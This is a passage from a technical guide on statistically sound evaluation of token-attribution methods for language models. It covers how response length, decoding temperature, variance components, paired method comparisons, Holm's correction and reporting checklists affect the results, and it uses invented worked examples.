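Both scores get much worse as the number of items rises. A response with eight items is longer, but it also draws on more of the prompt and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The scores would change somewhat even with perfect attributions. For example, if the evidence fills 20 per cent of the prompt, the top 10 per cent of tokens can contain at most half of it.

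The deletion area has a similar limit. If a response depends equally on m of a prompt's N sentences and their effects simply add up, the best possible ranking has a normalised area of m/(2N). With a 20-sentence prompt, that is 0.05 if the response depends on two sentences and 0.20 if it depends on eight, while a random order averages 0.50 in both cases. Experimenters can allow for this by reporting where each score falls between the random value and the best possible one.

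Cutting off the same response at different points is the cleanest way to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. An analyst can also sample several responses to the same question and compare the short ones with the long ones. Asking for "one sentence" or "a full paragraph" produces a wider range of lengths but also changes the prompt, so the analyst should hold that instruction fixed and exclude it from the features that can receive attribution.

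Prompt length needs a separate test because it affects different parts of the evaluation. A longer prompt adds features to rank, lowers the average precision of a random ordering and requires more runs for leave-one-out, but it adds no terms to the response's log-probability. To vary prompt length alone, the experimenter can insert irrelevant passages into the prompt and re-score the same stored response. Inserting them between the evidence and the response increases the distance between the two, as a longer response also does, while inserting them before the evidence leaves that distance unchanged.

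## How should sensitivity to decoding and length be reported?

To report how sensitive a score is to decoding, an experimenter has to compare how much the score changes between decoding settings with how much it changes between repeated runs at one setting. A single study can measure both if the experimenter plans for this before sampling any text.

### The design of one study

Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. A factor is nested if each of its levels belongs to only one level of another factor. Suppose an experimenter wants to compare two attribution methods, A and B, by their ROC AUC against labels:

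| Factor | Levels | Place in the design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 100 | crossed with decoding settings |
| Decoding settings | temperatures 0.2, 0.5 and 1 | crossed with prompts |
| Responses | 2 per prompt and setting | nested in prompt and setting |
| Length cut-offs | 50 and 200 tokens | crossed with responses |
| Attribution methods | A and B | crossed with responses |
| Method seeds | 2 per attribution | nested in responses |

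This takes 600 responses and 4,800 attributions. Responses are nested because the first response to a prompt at temperature 0.5 has no counterpart at temperature 1. Seeds are nested within responses because each response gets new ones. A method without randomness, such as a plain gradient, needs only one run per response.

Everything else stays fixed: the model version, the target score (log-probabilities at temperature 1), the eligible words, the labels, the AUC variant and each method's compute budget. Each cut-off uses the first tokens of the same stored response, and only responses that reach 200 tokens are used to compare lengths. If the labels mark the evidence for one answer and a response at temperature 1 gives a different one, the experimenter should report that response separately.

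The analysis should treat prompts and settings differently. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test items as random draws from a larger population and temperature as a fixed choice, like the dose of a drug. Experimenters want to generalise to other prompts, but they don't draw temperatures at random. Adding prompts reduces the noise from the choice of prompts but not a real effect of temperature, which should be reported alongside the average score.

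If an attribution study uses greedy decoding throughout, repeating a run can't average out the peculiarities of the one response it explains, though having only one response per prompt would save work. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a similar problem and advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. In its example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance across questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

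### Splitting the variation

The following AUC values are invented. They are for one method and one cut-off, with three prompts and two temperatures. Each combination of prompt and temperature (a cell) has two responses, and each response has two seeds.

| Prompt | Temperature | Response 1, two seeds | Response 2, two seeds | Cell mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62, 0.66 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.68 |
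| 1 | 1 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.81 |

The overall mean is 0.72. The prompt means are 0.62, 0.74 and 0.80, and the temperature means are 0.74 and 0.70. The calculation starts with a mean square for each source of variation. With P prompts, S settings, R responses per cell and M seeds per response, these are:

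| Source | Mean square | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | SRM × Σ(prompt mean − overall mean)² / (P − 1) | 0.0672 |
| Setting | PRM × Σ(setting mean − overall mean)² / (S − 1) | 0.0096 |
| Prompt × setting | RM × Σ(cell mean − prompt mean − setting mean + overall mean)² / ((P − 1)(S − 1)) | 0.0104 |
| Response | M × Σ(response mean − cell mean)² / (PS(R − 1)) | 0.0070 |
| Seed | Σ(AUC − response mean)² / (PSR(M − 1)) | 0.0005 |

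The "prompt × setting" row measures whether temperature affects some prompts more than others. Each mean square also contains noise from the sources nested below it, because a mean over two seeds still varies with the seeds. Subtracting that noise gives the variance due to each source:

seed = 0.0005

response = (0.0070 − 0.0005)/2 = 0.00325

prompt × setting = (0.0104 − 0.0070)/4 = 0.00085

prompt = (0.0672 − 0.0104)/8 = 0.0071

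At a fixed temperature, prompts account for 61 per cent of the variance of a single AUC value, responses for 28 per cent, the interaction of prompt and setting for 7 per cent and seeds for 4 per cent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, derives such estimates for benchmark scores. Each cell here has two responses because, as the chapter warns, an interaction cannot be separated from noise with only one trial per cell.

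The average AUC falls by 0.04 from temperature 0.5 to temperature 1. But the setting's mean square (0.0096) is smaller than the interaction's (0.0104), so differences between prompts and responses could easily produce that fall. The falls for the three prompts are 0.12, 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard error of 0.042 for their mean. With so few prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.22, so although the study found no effect of temperature, a large one is still possible.

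The standard error of the overall mean is 0.017 if the mean describes only these three prompts, since only responses and seeds then add noise. It rises to 0.053 if the mean describes prompts of this kind in general, because the choice of prompts adds more noise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks. NIST, the US standards institute that published the paper, uses the terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in its summary, *New Report*, and recommends stating which one a result refers to.

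The variance components also help to plan a larger study. The variance of the difference between two settings is

(2/P) × (prompt × setting + response/R + seed/(RM))

With the invented components, three ways of spending 240 attributions give:

| Prompts | Responses per cell | Seeds per response | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0.0120 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.0095 |
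| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0.0088 |

Adding prompts helps most here, though each new prompt needs labels. The third design also can't separate the response component from the interaction. Messing found a similar pattern on the MMLU exam, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used the same budget for new questions first. That plan came from a pilot of 30 questions, a more realistic size than the three prompts here.

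The experimenter can repeat the same calculation at each length cut-off. To test whether length matters, they subtract each response's AUC at 50 tokens from its AUC at 200 and analyse the differences. This cancels out anything that raises or lowers both scores equally.

### Averages, ranges and reversals

Once there are several settings and two methods, different summaries can favour different methods. These AUCs, also invented, are averages over 100 prompts:

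| Temperature | Cut-off | Method A | Method B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.68 | 0.71 | −0.03 |

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Range | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Worst case | 0.68 | 0.71 |
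| Largest change relative to the average | 8.1% | 1.4% |

Method A has the better average, but method B varies less and has the better worst case. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US and the UK, recommends the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It covers tests of models' abilities, but the same reasoning applies to attribution methods. A developer who always explains the first 50 tokens can use method A, while one who can't control temperature or length has a reason to prefer B.

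Relative change is the least useful of these summaries because it depends on where the scale starts. Method A's largest change is 8.1 per cent when measured from zero, but 25 per cent (0.06/0.24) when measured from the chance level of 0.5.

A reader who wants to choose a method may care most about how often the order reverses. Method A leads in five of the six conditions, so the order reverses in one. Noise can also cause reversals. If A's true lead is 0.01 and the measured lead has a standard error of 0.01, method B will lead in 16 per cent of runs, and two repeated runs at the same setting will give different winners 27 per cent of the time. A paper that reports the reversal rate between settings therefore also needs to report the rate between repeated runs.

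Feature rankings can also be unstable even when average scores are steady. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested scores for written descriptions of the features that sparse autoencoders find inside language models. For Pythia-160M, a small model, the mean of one score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when they drew new example texts from the same collection, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. For another score on that model, the random draw of examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the autoencoder's design for less than 7 per cent.

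van der Ben and colleagues measured the overlap of two top-k lists by the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An attribution study can do the same for words. If the five highest-ranked words at two temperatures have three in common, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. Two random lists of five from a 40-word prompt average 0.07, so the observed overlap is about six times chance.

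### The largest change and the control sweep

The largest change over many settings grows with the number of settings, even when nothing but noise is present. Suppose decoding has no effect and each setting's average AUC varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected gap between the highest and lowest averages is:

| Number of settings | Expected range from noise alone |
| --- | --- |
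| 2 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.025 |
| 18 | 0.036 |
| 54 | 0.046 |

A range of 0.05 would be strong evidence of an effect across two settings but unremarkable across 54. Pramanik and colleagues took their largest relative change over 54 settings.

A control sweep shows how much variation noise alone produces. The experimenter runs one decoding setting as many times as the real sweep has settings, using the same prompts but new responses and method seeds each time, then computes the same summary as for the real sweep, such as the range. One control sweep gives only one range, so the experimenter should repeat it several times and count how often the control range is at least as large as the real one. With 54 settings, this may take too much compute. The experimenter can instead make about 20 repeated runs, estimate the standard deviation of their averages, and simulate the range of 54 averages.

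Responses usually vary more at higher temperatures, so a control at temperature 0.2 would understate the noise in a sweep that goes up to 1. Running controls at both ends of the sweep shows how much the noise differs between them.

If noise and the effect of decoding are independent, their variances add, so subtracting the control's variance from the real sweep's estimates the variance due to decoding. The same subtraction doesn't work with ranges, because they don't add in this way. If the averages have a variance of 0.00025 in the real sweep and 0.00010 in the control, decoding accounts for about 0.00015, a standard deviation of 0.012.

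*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, a null test that compares two samples from the same model. It also uses equivalence tests, which suit a claim that decoding makes no difference. The experimenter decides in advance what change would be too small to matter, say 0.03, and claims stability only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03. The interval of −0.14 to 0.22 from the three-prompt example fails this test.

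### Comparing two methods on the same responses

Both methods should explain the same stored responses, so that any difficulty they share cancels in the difference between their AUCs. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B across n prompts and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference is

√( (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n )

When two methods are scored on the same 100 prompts, with standard deviations of 0.16 and a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the standard error of the difference in their mean scores is 0.010. With a separate set of 100 prompts for each method, it would be 0.023, and a lead of 0.03 would no longer be significant. Using the same prompts but different responses would lose part of this precision, because the variation between responses would no longer cancel. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error,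 its confidence interval and the correlation.

In this design, the bootstrap over prompts has to keep each prompt's responses, settings, cut-offs and seeds together. Accounting for this grouping can change an interval a lot. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages.

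Even with the right grouping, having too few prompts is a problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual normal approximation estimates uncertainty inadequately with fewer than a few hundred data points. In this design, the data points are the prompts, not the 4,800 attributions. Bootstrapping over a handful of prompts doesn't solve this, because it only resamples the same prompts.

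Testing every condition separately also produces false positives. If the methods were equally good everywhere, six independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one difference, and 54 tests would have a 94 per cent chance. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5 per cent. It compares the smallest of six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

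In the invented table, where each difference has a standard error of 0.010, method A's leads of 0.06 and 0.05 are clearly significant. Method B's lead of 0.03 is also significant, with a p-value of 0.0027. Method A's lead of 0.02 has a p-value of 0.046, which would be significant alone but is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/3. So A is better in two conditions, B is better in one, and three remain undecided. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides paired and clustered comparisons with corrections for multiple tests.

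These corrections don't account for publishing only a method's best setting. With noise of 0.01 and six equally good settings, the best one will look 0.013 better than it is, on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends choosing settings on separate items.

### A significant AUC of 0.510

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* reports a result that is statistically significant but tiny. A masked-diffusion model filled in the missing third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. At each of up to 32 steps, the researchers measured how much attribution fell on the surrounding sentences. They then asked whether this total was higher for stories where the new sentence shared more words with the original.

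The AUC here is the chance that a story from the better half has a higher total than one from the worse half, not a comparison of words with labels. Pooled over all steps, it was 0.510 (95 per cent interval 0.503 to 0.517, p = 0.0034).

An AUC of 0.510 means that 51 pairs in 100 are ordered correctly, only one more than expected by chance. The p-value is small because the pooled analysis includes 28,514 cells, each a combination of one story and one step. With that many independent cells, the standard error of a random AUC is 0.0034, so a difference of 0.010 is about three standard errors.

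The cells are not independent, since up to 32 of them come from the same story. If all the steps of a story carried the same information, there would be effectively only 1,000 observations, giving a standard error of 0.018 and a p-value of about 0.58. The steps differ somewhat, so the right figures probably lie between these and the ones that assume independence, and resampling whole stories would estimate them. The researchers label the pooled result "pseudo-replicated" and also report each step separately, with intervals from resampling stories. Those AUCs range from 0.485 to 0.533, and the smallest p-value is 0.076 before any correction for 32 tests. The researchers conclude that the amount of attribution on the context does not track the quality of the sentence.

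With about 13,000 independent stories, the same AUC of 0.510 would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. It still wouldn't be useful, because it means ordering only one more pair in 100 correctly than chance would.

### What to report

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, run several trials per item, record the model version and provider, and keep full logs. Attribution studies have further choices to record. The entries in the last column are invented.

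| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution setting | target score, what is held fixed, output explained, generation process, eligible features | summed log-probability at temperature 1; stored response held fixed; left-to-right model; credit to the user's words only |
| Labels and source | who made them, from what instructions, and how well they agreed | two annotators marked evidence for the correct answer; κ = 0.80 |
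| AUC variant | type of curve, averaging or pooling, signs, ties, merging of tokens | ROC AUC averaged over prompts; signed scores; ties count half; token scores summed |
| Random baseline | how scores were drawn, and the best simple rule | random token scores, summed by word: 0.53; content words first: 0.68 |
| Removal operator | operator used by each method and by any removal test | method A deletes words; method B uses gradients; no removal test |
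| Decoding settings | all sampling settings, model version, responses per setting | temperatures 0.2, 0.5 and 1; no top-p, top-k or repetition penalty; 2 responses each |
| Length handling | sum or mean, cut-offs, treatment of short responses | sum over the first 50 and 200 tokens; responses under 200 tokens excluded (9%) |
| Uncertainty | number of prompts, unit of resampling, paired difference, control sweep, reversals, correction | 100 prompts, resampled whole; A − B = 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04); range for A 0.10, control 0.03; order reversed in 1 of 6 conditions; Holm's correction |
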